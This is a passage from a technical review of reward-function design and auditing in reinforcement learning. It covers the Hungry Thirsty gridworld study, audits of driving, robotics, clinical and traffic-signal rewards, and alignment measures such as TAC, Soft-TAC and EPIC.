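Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for the same task. The participants came from four US research universities and included a postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates. The study defined experts broadly, as people who had research experience with reinforcement learning or had passed a class that covered it in depth. Each participant had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and the four reward numbers, train at least three agents, and submit the best combination. They thought aloud as they worked, and software plotted both the task metric and the return from their own reward. They received $40, plus $10 if an agent trained on their submission came in the top ten. The first 12 struggled on the 6×6 grid, so the other 18 worked on a 4×4 one.

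Every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone, so participants didn't need to shape the reward, but 97 per cent of them did. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and only two people kept their first.

To test whether a submitted reward encoded the task, the researchers computed its best policy with value iteration, which works out the policy from the environment's rules without trial runs. They then compared its fed steps with those of the best policy for (0, 0, 1, 1). With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submissions passed. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 did. The best policy for the other 16, or 53 per cent, did not match the task in at least one layout. This result is the firmest in the paper because it doesn't depend on noisy training runs.

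The finding on overfitting is less firm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, the study counts 15 (68 per cent) as having overfit. This means that at least one reward function they had rejected beat their final choice by 20,000 fed steps with any one of DDQN, PPO or A2C at standard settings. One of the 15 tried (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1), which gave 138,092 fed steps with DDQN, but submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100), which gave 1,031.

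That test is lenient. Over 5,000 episodes, 20,000 steps is only four per episode, and with three algorithms and several rejected rewards, a rejected reward has many chances to beat the chosen one. The test also leaves out the participant's own algorithm and settings, so it does not check the first inequality in the definition, that the chosen reward was better where its designer tuned it. An alternative test in the paper's appendix averages over the three algorithms before comparing. By that measure, 11 of 24 participants, or 46 per cent, overfit. Participants also had no reason to avoid overfitting, since the bonus depended on how the reward performed with the algorithm they had chosen.

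Overfitting can also mislead readers of a paper's results. Researchers often remove one component of an algorithm and retrain to see whether it helps. If they tuned the reward with the complete algorithm, performance may drop because the reward doesn't suit the remaining algorithm, even if the component is useless. Readers can't detect this from the printed formula. They also usually can't learn from a published paper which rewards its designer rejected, or why, but the researchers here had a record of both.

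### Scoring moments instead of sums

In 83 per cent of the recorded sessions, the participant explained the four numbers by saying how good or bad each condition was. Only 30 per cent said anything about how reward would add up over time. Booth and colleagues conclude that so many rewards were invalid mainly because people use the numbers to grade each moment, while the algorithm maximises their sum.

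One participant, P25, reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best, being hungry and thirsty is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. These judgements are sensible, since the agent cannot eat when thirsty. But the best policy under the resulting reward, (−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1), is to stand at the water and drink forever.

For example, suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the small grid, and the agent has just drunk. If it reaches the food without getting thirsty, it can eat ten times on average, becoming thirsty the last time it eats.

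| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the food | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eats, still not thirsty | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Eats once more and becomes thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walks back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Drinks | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 |
| Stays at the water and drinks instead | 29 | 0.3 | 8.7 |

The agent gets more than three times as much reward by never eating as it does from a trip on which it manages to eat. On about 61 per cent of trips, it gets thirsty before it can eat and has to turn back, losing 1 per step.

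The next table includes the failed trips and gives the average reward per step. It also covers the reward (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1), designed by participant P23. Both calculations are new and assume that an agent that drinks at every step never gets thirsty.

| Reward function | Distance between food and water | Goes for food | Keeps drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| P25 | 3 steps | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| P25 | 9 steps | −0.08 | 0.30 |
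| P23 | 3 steps | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| P23 | 9 steps | 0.39 | 0.50 |

For P23, the numbers match the paper's finding that the reward is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners and invalid when they are in opposite ones. A designer who trained a few agents and happened to draw layouts with food and water close together would see nothing wrong. P23 had remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food, yet the function P23 submitted gives 0.5 for that condition.

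The diagnosis fits these cases, but the evidence for it is mostly qualitative. Grading conditions one by one is risky but does not always produce an invalid reward. Only 16 of the 30 submissions were invalid, so at least 9 of the 25 people who graded this way must have written valid rewards. The software may also have encouraged this habit by having designers enter a separate number for each of the four conditions. However, an earlier study by Knox and Stone found the same short-sightedness in non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback, without entering a number for each condition.

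### Beyond one gridworld

The obvious weakness of these experiments is that they used only one tiny environment. The reward's four numbers don't depend on location, which leaves less room for shaping than a driving reward has, so overfitting could well be worse elsewhere. Participants also had only an hour, far less than a researcher would spend on a reward for publication. With more time, some might have noticed an agent that never left the water, but a real task also has many more situations to overlook.

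Nobody appears to have repeated the overfitting experiments on a larger task, but some later work is relevant. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) found that the best algorithm settings depend on the reward weights and vice versa, though the strength of this dependence varied. Searching for both together matched or beat searching for one at a time. This agrees with a suggestion by Booth and colleagues that automated methods should not fix the reward before tuning everything else.

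*LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by contrast, suggests that a reward tuned on one algorithm can still help another. It used a language model to write extra reward terms and extra descriptions of the state, selected the best with the algorithm TD3, and found that they also improved results with PPO and SAC. But the reward terms were added together with the new state descriptions, which may explain the improvement, and an improvement over having no extra terms doesn't show that these were the best ones for PPO.

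*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems that automate the trial and error. A language model writes several reward functions, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the most successful one. In one run on a button-pressing task for a robot arm, the eight rewards it wrote led to success rates from 0 to 89 per cent. Of the 30 design choices tested for such systems, only four clearly helped across tasks and methods. This result only indirectly supports the claim that rewards themselves fail to carry over, because it concerns the procedure for finding them.

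The same paper shows the advantage Booth and colleagues had in using a task metric that was right by definition. Two of its authors watched simulated humanoid robots trained to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, the hand-written reward that comes with the benchmark, but the raters thought all nine moved unnaturally. A designer who has only a metric like the reference reward may tune a reward for weeks without discovering that it is wrong.

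Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) report the result most at odds with the gridworld study in *Goals vs. Rewards*. They asked people without AI expertise to specify a behaviour they had seen in a video, either by listing the facts that should be true at the end or by assigning points. The team expected goals to be easier. In the main study, with 15 participants and three tasks, 47 per cent of the reward functions were correct but only 18 per cent of the goals, largely because people listed facts that were true midway through the behaviour but not at the end. In two follow-ups with changes to the videos or the task, about two thirds of the reward functions were correct, and a similar share of the goals. Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts are not as bad at writing rewards as researchers assume.

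The two studies are compatible. Even in the follow-ups, where the test was easier, a third of the rewards were wrong. A reward had to reproduce only one demonstrated behaviour, whereas Hungry Thirsty required the right policy in all 12 layouts. The tasks were also deterministic, and Rani and colleagues point out that the agents could not get stuck in loops. Because an agent could not do anything like stand at the water for 200 steps, a participant who graded each moment by how good it looked was much less likely to go wrong. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) returned to a modified Hungry Thirsty, where agents can get stuck this way, to test whether practitioners choose better rewards when guided by a numerical measure of alignment.

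## Later audits of published rewards, in driving and in other fields

The 2021 audit of driving rewards covers papers only up to 2020. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, by Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, covers driving rewards published as late as 2023. They sorted the terms of each reward function into four categories: safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. They left out terms meant only to help the agent learn, such as bonuses for exploration.

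They don't report their sample size or how they selected the sample. The papers they cite for each way of combining terms add up to 28 hand-written reward functions. At least six of these come from papers that were also in the 2021 audit, including CARLA, CIRL and *LeTS-Drive*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

### Twenty-eight rewards, term by term

Twelve of the papers use a flat penalty for collisions:

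r_safety = x if there is a collision, and 0 otherwise

Here x is a negative number that the designer picks. Abouelazm and colleagues object that the penalty is then the same for a bump at low speed as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Three of the twelve papers date from 2022 or 2023, so the practice continued after the period of the first audit. A few designers do account for severity. CIRL subtracts half as much for hitting an object such as a tree as for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, and the penalty in *LeTS-Drive* grows with the square of the speed.

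All these penalties apply only once the car has hit something, so a near miss scores the same as a wide berth. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore recommend adding a term based on time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or direction:

r_safety = f(TTC) if TTC is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise

where f might be −1/TTC, so that the penalty grows as the danger gets closer. This recommendation would probably fail the first of the eight checks, because keeping a distance from other cars is a way of driving and not a result of the drive. One could reply that near misses frighten passengers, which is a result people care about. But the penalty applies at every step, so its total depends on the length of a time step, and a crash that ends the episode also ends the penalties.

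The review objects to progress terms mainly because many of them reward a car for driving away from its destination. Thirteen of the papers measure progress by speed or distance travelled, neither of which depends on direction. Two measure the distance to the goal, one of them explicitly in a straight line. Straight-line distance causes a different problem when the road isn't straight. Suppose the destination is 300 metres away on the far bank of a river, and the only bridge is 1 km upstream, so the route is 2.3 km long. The table shows the reward under each measure, at 1 point per metre.

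| Drive | Distance travelled | Reduction in straight-line distance | Reduction in remaining route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the route and arrives | 2,300 | 300 | 2,300 |
| Follows the route and stops in the middle of the bridge | 1,150 | −711 | 1,150 |
| Drives 2.3 km downstream, away from the bridge | 2,300 | −2,019 | −2,300 |

Distance travelled gives the first and third drives the same score. The straight-line measure scores them differently, but a car that has correctly driven halfway scores 711 points lower than one that never left. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend measuring the remaining route, which ranks all three drives sensibly.

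Knox and colleagues noticed a weakness in even this measure when they tried to design a progress term themselves. A car that always stops exactly halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off, but the group would much prefer the second car for their own commutes.

Nine of the 28 reward functions contain nothing about comfort, and at least four of those date from 2022 or 2023. The others penalise high acceleration, jerk or sharp steering, but none covers the full definition of comfort that the review adopts from earlier work. Two penalise hard braking, which could discourage emergency stops. Most papers cover only basic traffic rules, such as staying in lane, and none enforces a speed limit strictly. The penalty grows as the car goes further over the limit, so a car can still earn a higher total reward by speeding if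 the reward for progress is large enough.

Abouelazm and colleagues also found no reward function that adapts to its context, which they take to include the region, the weather and the type of road. This finding depends on the definition of context, because they cite five papers whose reward formula switches according to features of the current situation. They consider these switches too dependent on expert knowledge and too hard to extend to real traffic.

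### How the terms add up

The review is most critical of the way designers combine these terms. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, most papers use a plain sum:

r = r_safety + r_progress + r_comfort + r_rules

Others multiply each term by a weight before adding them. Of the cited papers, 13 use a plain sum, nine use hand-tuned weights, five use switches and one uses a strict order of priority. The plain sum is therefore the most common method, but "most" is an overstatement because fewer than half of the papers use it.

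They argue that a plain sum gives safety the same weight as progress, but the designer also sets the balance by choosing the size of each term. Isele and colleagues' junction reward is a plain sum that subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each step, so one collision is penalized as much as 1,000 steps of waiting. Rewriting it with a weight of 1,000 on collisions and 1 on time would change only the scale. An auditor has to look at the numbers inside the terms to see how a function trades safety against progress.

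The review contains no such calculation. Its method is closest to the check for missing attributes, which an auditor can do by reading, and its conclusions can differ from those of the calculations. For example, Abouelazm and colleagues count CARLA's damage term among the better safety terms because it reflects severity, and object only that damage is hard to measure outside a simulator. But CARLA's reward is far higher for the crash than for the parked car. The same is true of CIRL's reward, which also distinguishes between kinds of collision. The junction reward uses the flat penalty that the review criticises, but it is one of only two functions that ranked the parked car higher in the original calculations.

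Sorting terms takes little time per paper and needs no assumptions about speeds or routes, which probably explains how three people could cover more reward functions than the first audit did. Sorting shows what designers tend to leave out, but it doesn't show whether the terms they include are large enough to matter.

### A paraphrase that changes the cause

Abouelazm and colleagues describe the best-known finding of the 2021 audit in a way that does not match the calculations. In their version, an obstacle blocks the road, and the car may crash into it because the penalties for waiting eventually exceed the penalty for a collision. They attribute this example to Knox and colleagues, whose idle car is standing where its owner parked it, not stuck behind an obstacle.

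The cause of the ranking is also different. In all seven functions that scored the crash higher, the crashing car had a positive return because it earned more reward during the first half of the drive than it lost in the collision. The parked car had a return of 0 in four of the seven and 25 in a fifth, so it lost nothing overall by waiting. In the roundabout reward, the parked car lost 50 points, but the crash scored 601.5, so the ranking would be the same without a penalty for waiting. Only the reward by Wang and colleagues ranks the crash higher because of penalties for standing still, and that result depends on an uncertain assumption about the car's target speed.

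The roundabout reward can favour crashing over a long wait in traffic, so the flaw described in the paraphrase is real, but it is a separate flaw and needs a different repair. A designer who learned about the audit from the review might remove the penalty for waiting and consider the problem solved. For at least six of the seven functions, this would not change the ranking, and the designer would still need to raise the collision penalty or reduce the reward for progress.

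### Priorities instead of weights

To address badly chosen weights, Abouelazm and colleagues propose rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues developed for planning a car's movements. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. The planner compares two drives by which rules each one breaks and how important those rules are. The designer sets priorities instead of weights, and can learn some of the priorities from data.

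Suppose that one rule forbids collisions and a less important one requires progress. The car that crashes halfway breaks the more important rule and the parked car breaks only the other, so the parked car ranks higher however long the route is. The flaw in the seven functions was that enough progress could make up for a collision.

An indifference point exists only if some chance of a crash is small enough to be worth taking. If avoiding collisions always has priority over progress, and the comparison accounts for probabilities, then even a one-in-a-million chance of a crash makes staying parked the better choice. Ignoring risks below a set threshold would solve this. The one paper in the review with a strict order of priority does use thresholds, but Abouelazm and colleagues favour rulebooks partly because rulebooks don't need them.

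According to the review, planners have used rulebooks successfully, but a planner only has to choose the best of several candidate movements. A reinforcement learning agent needs a numerical reward at every step, and the review leaves open how to derive one from a ranking of whole drives. To account for context, it suggests reward machines, which divide a task into stages with a separate reward for each, but it acknowledges that someone would have to define the transitions between stages.

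### Robots that hop backwards

An auditor with a simulator can run a behaviour to calculate its return instead of estimating it on paper. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did this for two sets of reference rewards that other researchers use to measure progress. The first came from HumanoidBench, a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid robot learns tasks such as walking and crawling. The paper summarises the walking reward as a product of three quantities, measured at each of 1,000 steps: how upright the robot stands, how close its forward speed comes to 1 metre per second, and how little effort it uses. The benchmark counts a return of 700 as success.

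The team collected its 67 walking and crawling policies from several systems in which a language model writes the reward. They include the nine that earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward but looked unnatural. The raters' judgement of those nine is not very informative by itself, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for this benchmark were the lowest possible. The more important result is that some flailing policies could still earn a high return.

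These policies alone do not prove that the reference reward is at fault. They trained on rewards the language model wrote, not on the reference reward, although some systems used the reference reward to choose between candidates. The strange movement could have come from the generated rewards or from the learning algorithm, since reinforcement learning often finds odd ways of moving.

The team ruled out these explanations by scripting two policies, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the nine. A scripted policy has no training reward and learns nothing, so its high return must come from the function that calculated it. The comparison of a crash with a parked car uses the same reasoning, except that here the simulator calculates the rewards. The learned policies also show that such behaviour can arise through training,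 as well as through a person's deliberate search.

The hopping robot is easy to explain, because the summary of the walking reward doesn't mention which way the robot faces or how it moves its legs. The rocking robot is harder to explain, because a robot that stays in one place should earn little from a reward that multiplies posture by forward speed. Either it earns reward on each forward swing, or the code sets looser conditions than the summary describes. An auditor would have to read the code to find out which.

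The scripted policies show that the reference reward can give a high return to behaviour that is plainly not walking, though a normal walk might earn even more. This is a serious fault in a benchmark, because researchers who see a high score will assume that the robot walks. It would be a worse fault in training if such behaviour earned more than a normal walk, since a perfect optimiser would then avoid walking altogether. Calculating the return of a normal walk would show whether it does.

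The other set of reference rewards came from Assistax, a benchmark in which a robot arm helps a patient with tasks such as eating and brushing teeth. A policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The paper cites a safety standard for robots to show that this would cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a second Assistax reward, which represents the patient's preferences.

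The Assistax reference reward includes terms for contact force, distance, orientation and speed, so a reviewer who sorted its terms into categories would find that it covers force. The policy's high score suggests that the force term is too weak, or has the wrong shape, to offset what the robot gains from the other terms. The evidence is one policy and one force peak in a simulation, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

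Watching the policies would not have reliably revealed this. The raters scored 257 clips from four benchmarks on whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally. On Meta-World, a set of simple robot-arm tasks, their completion ratings closely followed the benchmark's own score, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean both ranked the clips identically). On Assistax the correlation was only 0.36, partly because the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the patient.

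Both raters were authors of the paper. They did not know which system had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study and were more familiar with the tasks than most people would be. Their ratings agreed well on completion (rank correlation 0.83) and less well on naturalness (0.54). The team acknowledges that two authors may not represent people in general, but expects most people to agree that the humanoid policies look wrong. The returns of the scripted policies and the force on the patient's arm were measured, so they do not depend on the raters.

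### Rewards for treating patients

There seem to be few comparable audits outside driving and robotics. In medicine, several works describe or classify published rewards, mostly for agents that learn from hospital records how to treat patients in intensive care. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviews 21 papers published from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them on drug dosing. Unlike the driving review, it lists its databases, search terms and reasons for excluding papers.

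The simplest rewards they describe depend only on whether the patient survives. Weng and colleagues, who studied blood sugar targets for patients with sepsis, gave 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and subtracted 100 if not. Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one in the driving audit) gave 15 points if the patient was alive at discharge from hospital and subtracted 15 if not. Prasad and colleagues instead gave rewards during treatment. Their agent, which decides when to take a patient off a ventilator, loses points for each additional hour on the machine and gains some if the patient's vital signs are steady afterwards.

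*Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) divides six papers on critically ill patients into three that reward only the outcome and three that also use intermediate rewards. In both groups, it argues, discounting makes it hard to interpret the values that the agent learns. A calculation made for this report shows that discounting can also affect which treatment scores higher. Suppose a reward gives 100 points for survival and −100 for death, both after n steps, and the patient survives with probability p. The expected discounted return is then

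100 × γⁿ × (2p − 1)

The table uses a γ of 0.99 and compares a quick treatment with a slow one for two imaginary patients.

| Patient | Treatment | Chance of survival | Steps until the outcome | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | Quick | 72% | 20 | 36.0 |
| Moderately ill | Slow | 80% | 60 | 32.8 |
| Very ill | Quick | 40% | 20 | −16.4 |
| Very ill | Slow | 36% | 60 | −15.3 |

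In both cases the treatment with the lower chance of survival scores higher. Discounting favours reaching the probable reward sooner for the moderately ill patient, and delaying the probable penalty for the very ill one. Without discounting, the reward ranks both pairs of treatments by survival. Some doctors and patients might accept such trades, since a shorter illness and a few more days of life both have value, but someone who sets γ to 0.99 to make learning stable is not judging whether those trades are worthwhile.

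*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) compares the rewards in several sepsis papers. It considers rewards based only on survival simpler and less prone to misspecification than those based on the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure. But survival rewards are sparse, so the agent needs more data and estimates of a policy's performance are less certain. The paper also, in effect, applies the check for unsafe shaping. One published reward penalises any increase in the patient's estimated risk of death, and the paper warns that this penalty may change what the agent learns because it lacks the form that guarantees policy invariance.

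That reward may be close to the safe form. If the penalty equals the increase in the log of the likelihood of death, and Φ is minus that log, the reward for a step is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the safe form without its γ. Without the γ, successive terms do not fully cancel in a discounted sum, and a fraction 1 − γ of the potential remains at each step. With γ at 0.99 this is 1 per cent per step, but it adds up over a long stay. The safe form also requires the potential to be zero at the end, and minus the log of an estimated likelihood of death will not usually be zero.

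Auditors in medicine have an advantage over those in driving, because hospital records contain thousands of real trajectories whose outcomes are known. Weng and colleagues extracted hourly data for 5,565 patients. According to Liu and colleagues, Weng's group plotted the values their agent had learned against mortality in separate test data, and found the lowest mortality where the values were highest. This tests the learned values, not the reward, which was itself defined by mortality. Plotting mortality against the returns from a reward based on organ failure or vital signs would be more informative, because it would show whether any patients who died had scored higher than patients who recovered.

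### Rewards for traffic lights

Researchers in traffic signal control have compared published rewards by training agents on them. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020) notes that earlier surveys could not attribute differences in results to the reward, because the papers they covered also differed in other ways and measured success differently. The study therefore trained agents with different rewards in one simulation of a junction in Greater Manchester, with realistic sensors and signal timings, and scored them all by total waiting time. Agents that maximised traffic speed had the lowest average waiting times at every level of demand, and did significantly better than those with other rewards from the literature.

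This helps an engineer choose a reward for a similar junction, but it is weaker evidence about the rewards themselves, because an agent can do badly under a reward that ranks behaviour correctly but is hard to learn from. For example, a reward equal to minus the total waiting time would by definition rank policies as the study's metric does, yet an agent trained on it could still cause longer waits than one trained on speed. Booth and colleagues' experiments suggest that the rewards' order might also change with another algorithm or other settings. Calculating each reward's return for a good and a bad signal plan, on the same recorded hour of traffic, would distinguish rewards that rank the plans wrongly from those that are only hard to learn from.

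## Measures and tools that automate parts of the checks

The hand-made preference test checks whether a reward function ranks a pair of drives, such as a crash and a parked car, in the preferred order. One reversed pair is enough to show a flaw, but the test does not show which of two flawed drafts is closer to right. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* replaces the yes-or-no result with a number from −1 to 1, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). Its authors include Knox and Booth, so the measure comes from the same circle of researchers as the driving audit and the gridworld experiments.

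### From one pair to a coefficient

The coefficient needs a set of trajectory pairs that a person has ranked, a reward function and a discount factor. Either side of a pair can be a gamble instead of a single trajectory, such as a car that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth. The person can declare a tie and does not have to rank every possible pair. The auditor calculates the expected discounted return of both sides of each ranked pair, and counts four kinds of pair:

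- P, pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order
- Q, pairs that they put in opposite orders
- X₀, pairs that only the reward function ties
- Y₀, pairs that only the person ties

The coefficient is then

TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

Kendall's tau-b is a tie-adjusted form of the rank correlation used in Booth and colleagues' experiments. Without ties, it is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree.

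The paper works through a small driving example with four options, one of them a gamble.

| Option | Return | Rank by return | Rank by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrives with probability 0.9, otherwise crashes | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four options make six pairs. The person's ranking and the reward function's ranking differ only in the order of the gamble and the parked car, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

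A larger crash penalty removes the disagreement. If a crash costs C points, the gamble is worth 9 − 0.1C, which equals the parked car's return when C is 90. At that value the reward function ties the pair, and the coefficient rises to 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. With any larger penalty it is 1. But the coefficient tests only the crash risk in the table. With a penalty of 100, a car that crashes on 8 per cent of its trips still scores higher than the parked car, and the coefficient won't reflect this unless somebody ranks a gamble with that risk.

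A low positive score can also mislead, because it might suggest that the reward function is roughly right. Under the undiscounted returns that Knox and colleagues calculated for CARLA (1,003 for success, 501 for a crash and 0 for staying parked), the same four options produce two reversed pairs and a coefficient of 0.33. The coefficient is positive even though the reward function scores a guaranteed crash far above staying parked. It gives every pair the same weight, however strongly people feel about it.

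### Changes that leave the score alone

A useful measure should give equivalent reward functions the same score. The paper proves that the coefficient does not change when all rewards are multiplied by a positive number or have a constant added to them. Potential-based shaping does not change it either, provided that both sides of each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Shaping lowers each expected return by the average potential of the starting states, which cancels when the starts match. When the starts differ, there is always some potential that reverses the order of the pair.

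These proofs assume that trajectories never end. If a crash ends the episode, adding a constant can change how drives rank, as it did for the car stuck in a jam, and the coefficient should then change too.

### Choosing between two reward functions

To test whether the coefficient helps, the researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between reward functions for a modified Hungry Thirsty, a gridworld in which an agent must drink before it can eat. Each participant saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, and was told it came from a domain expert. They then judged 12 pairs of reward functions, four under each of three conditions. In the first condition, they saw only the reward functions. The second added each function's coefficient, and the third also added a plot of where each function's ranking differed from the expert's.

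A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen function did better on the task metric, the number of fed steps. The researchers averaged over three learning algorithms and many settings so that the result would not depend on one lucky setting.

| Condition | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
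| With the coefficient and the plot | 95% | 1.83 |

The differences from the first condition are statistically significant in both columns. Without the coefficient, 55 per cent of participants did no better than guessing. With it, participants took about half as long on average, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The time comparison also leaves out the time somebody would need to rank the trajectories.

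The "expert" that ranked the trajectories in this study was the task metric, which also decided the correct answers. The result therefore shows that agreement with the metric on 12 trajectories is a good guide to which reward function will train better agents, as judged by the same metric. The study did not test how well the coefficient works with rankings from a person, who may be inconsistent or misjudge a clip.

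The choices were also more clear-cut than most that a designer faces. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on one function averaged 30 to 52 fed steps per episode, while agents trained on the other averaged fewer than two. In all 12, the better function was the one that gave less reward for being hungry but not thirsty. Anyone who knew that rule could have chosen correctly every time by reading the functions, and three participants made no mistakes without the coefficient. The others had the same four numbers but could not tell what mattered, which is a fair argument for giving people a calculation.

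### Tuning eight weights by hand

Choosing between two finished reward functions is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the reward function of Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags, and asked them to set its eight weights. The preferences this time came from one author, who watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs.

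After every change of weights, all participants saw the returns of both trajectories in each pair, so they could check the order themselves. Six of them also saw the coefficient. The experiment therefore tests the value of a summary more than that of new information. The researchers trained agents on each person's final weights and measured how often the lander touched down on the pad.

| | Without the coefficient (5 people) | With the coefficient (6 people) |
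|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 20% | 63% |
| Individual success rates | 0, 0, 0, 0, 99% | 0, 17, 60, 99, 100, 100% |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 4.07 | 2.81 |
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |

The difference in success is barely significant (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test). The groups are so small that the evidence would be much weaker if one more person in the first group had found good weights.

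Across all 11 people, the rank correlation between coefficient and success rate is about 0.51. The three lowest coefficients, from 0.24 to 0.42, belong to functions with a clear sign error. Two rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and one rewarded it for crashing. None of the three ever produced a landing on the pad. Higher coefficients are less informative. A function with a coefficient of 0.62 succeeded every time, while one with 0.68 never did.

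Part of the mismatch arises because the coefficient does not measure how easy a reward function is to learn from. One participant set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing. The resulting function scored 0.73, among the higher values, but agents trained on it reached the pad only 17 per cent of the time, probably because they seldom landed safely by chance and so had little to learn from.

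### Learning the weights instead

Even with the coefficient, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also had a computer search for weights that maximise it. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for this, because it stays flat as the weights change and then jumps when a pair switches order. They replaced it with a smooth approximation, Soft-TAC, which is the average over all ranked pairs of

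y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The function tanh maps the difference in returns to a value between −1 and 1, and α sets how sharply that value changes with the difference. As α grows, the average approaches the coefficient if there are no ties.

The usual method of learning rewards from preferences minimises cross-entropy, a loss that grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. One mislabelled pair can therefore shift the weights a lot. Under Soft-TAC, a pair's influence fades once the prediction for it is badly wrong, so the learner in effect ignores pairs it cannot fit.

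In three standard simulations, the advantage over cross-entropy was small or uncertain. In Lunar Lander, agents reached the pad 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent with cross-entropy, but the difference was not significant. With the simulator's own reward function, they reached it 100 per cent of the time. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the two methods had average returns of 1,011 and 991, far below the 2,540 of agents trained on the true reward.

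The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Each method learned a weight for progress along the track from 1,429 comparisons of laps, which the researchers labelled automatically by lap time. Soft-TAC learned a weight of 7.0 and cross-entropy 0.5, compared with the default of 1.0. The resulting agents' best laps averaged 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC's weight, 277.7 with cross-entropy's and 276.0 with the default. The researchers traced the low cross-entropy weight to a subset of pairs that the model got wrong, whose effect cancelled that of the correct pairs.

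An auditor should not treat the coefficient on the training pairs as evidence that a reward function learned this way is sound, because the search raised that coefficient as far as it could. Pairs not used in training, preferably ranked by someone else, would give a less biased score.

### Distances between reward functions

Another approach compares two reward functions directly, without asking people to rank trajectories. The best-known measure is EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues published in 2021. It samples a set of single steps, finds the reward each function gives for each step, and measures how closely the two lists of rewards agree. Two functions that differ only by shaping can produce very different lists, so EPIC first converts both functions to a standard form, a process called canonicalisation.

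For a step from state s to state s′, and leaving actions aside, the standard form is

C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

where m(s) is the average reward for a step from s to a randomly drawn state, and M is the average of m over all states. A two-state world shows that this removes shaping. Suppose the task has no reward of its own, the potential is 0 in state A and 1 in state B, and γ is 0.9. Then m is 0.45 in A and −0.55 in B, and M is −0.05.

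| Step | Shaping reward | + γm(s′) | − m(s) | − γM | Standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0.405 | −0.45 | 0.045 | 0 |
| A to B | 0.9 | −0.495 | −0.45 | 0.045 | 0 |
| B to A | −1 | 0.405 | 0.55 | 0.045 | 0 |
| B to B | −0.1 | −0.495 | 0.55 | 0.045 | 0 |

This step removes all the shaping. If the task had a reward of its own, the step would leave only that reward's standard form, whatever shaping the designer had added.

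EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised lists, which ignores differences of scale, and converts it to a distance:

distance = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

Identical functions are at distance 0, exact opposites at 1, and unrelated ones at about 0.71.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* points out that EPIC and its successors measure how far a reward function is from a trusted one. An auditor usually has no trusted reward function for the task, because if one existed, the designer could have used it. Measuring the distance between two candidates shows that they differ, but not which is better. The measure is more useful when somebody has simplified a reward function they already accept, or learned an approximation to it.

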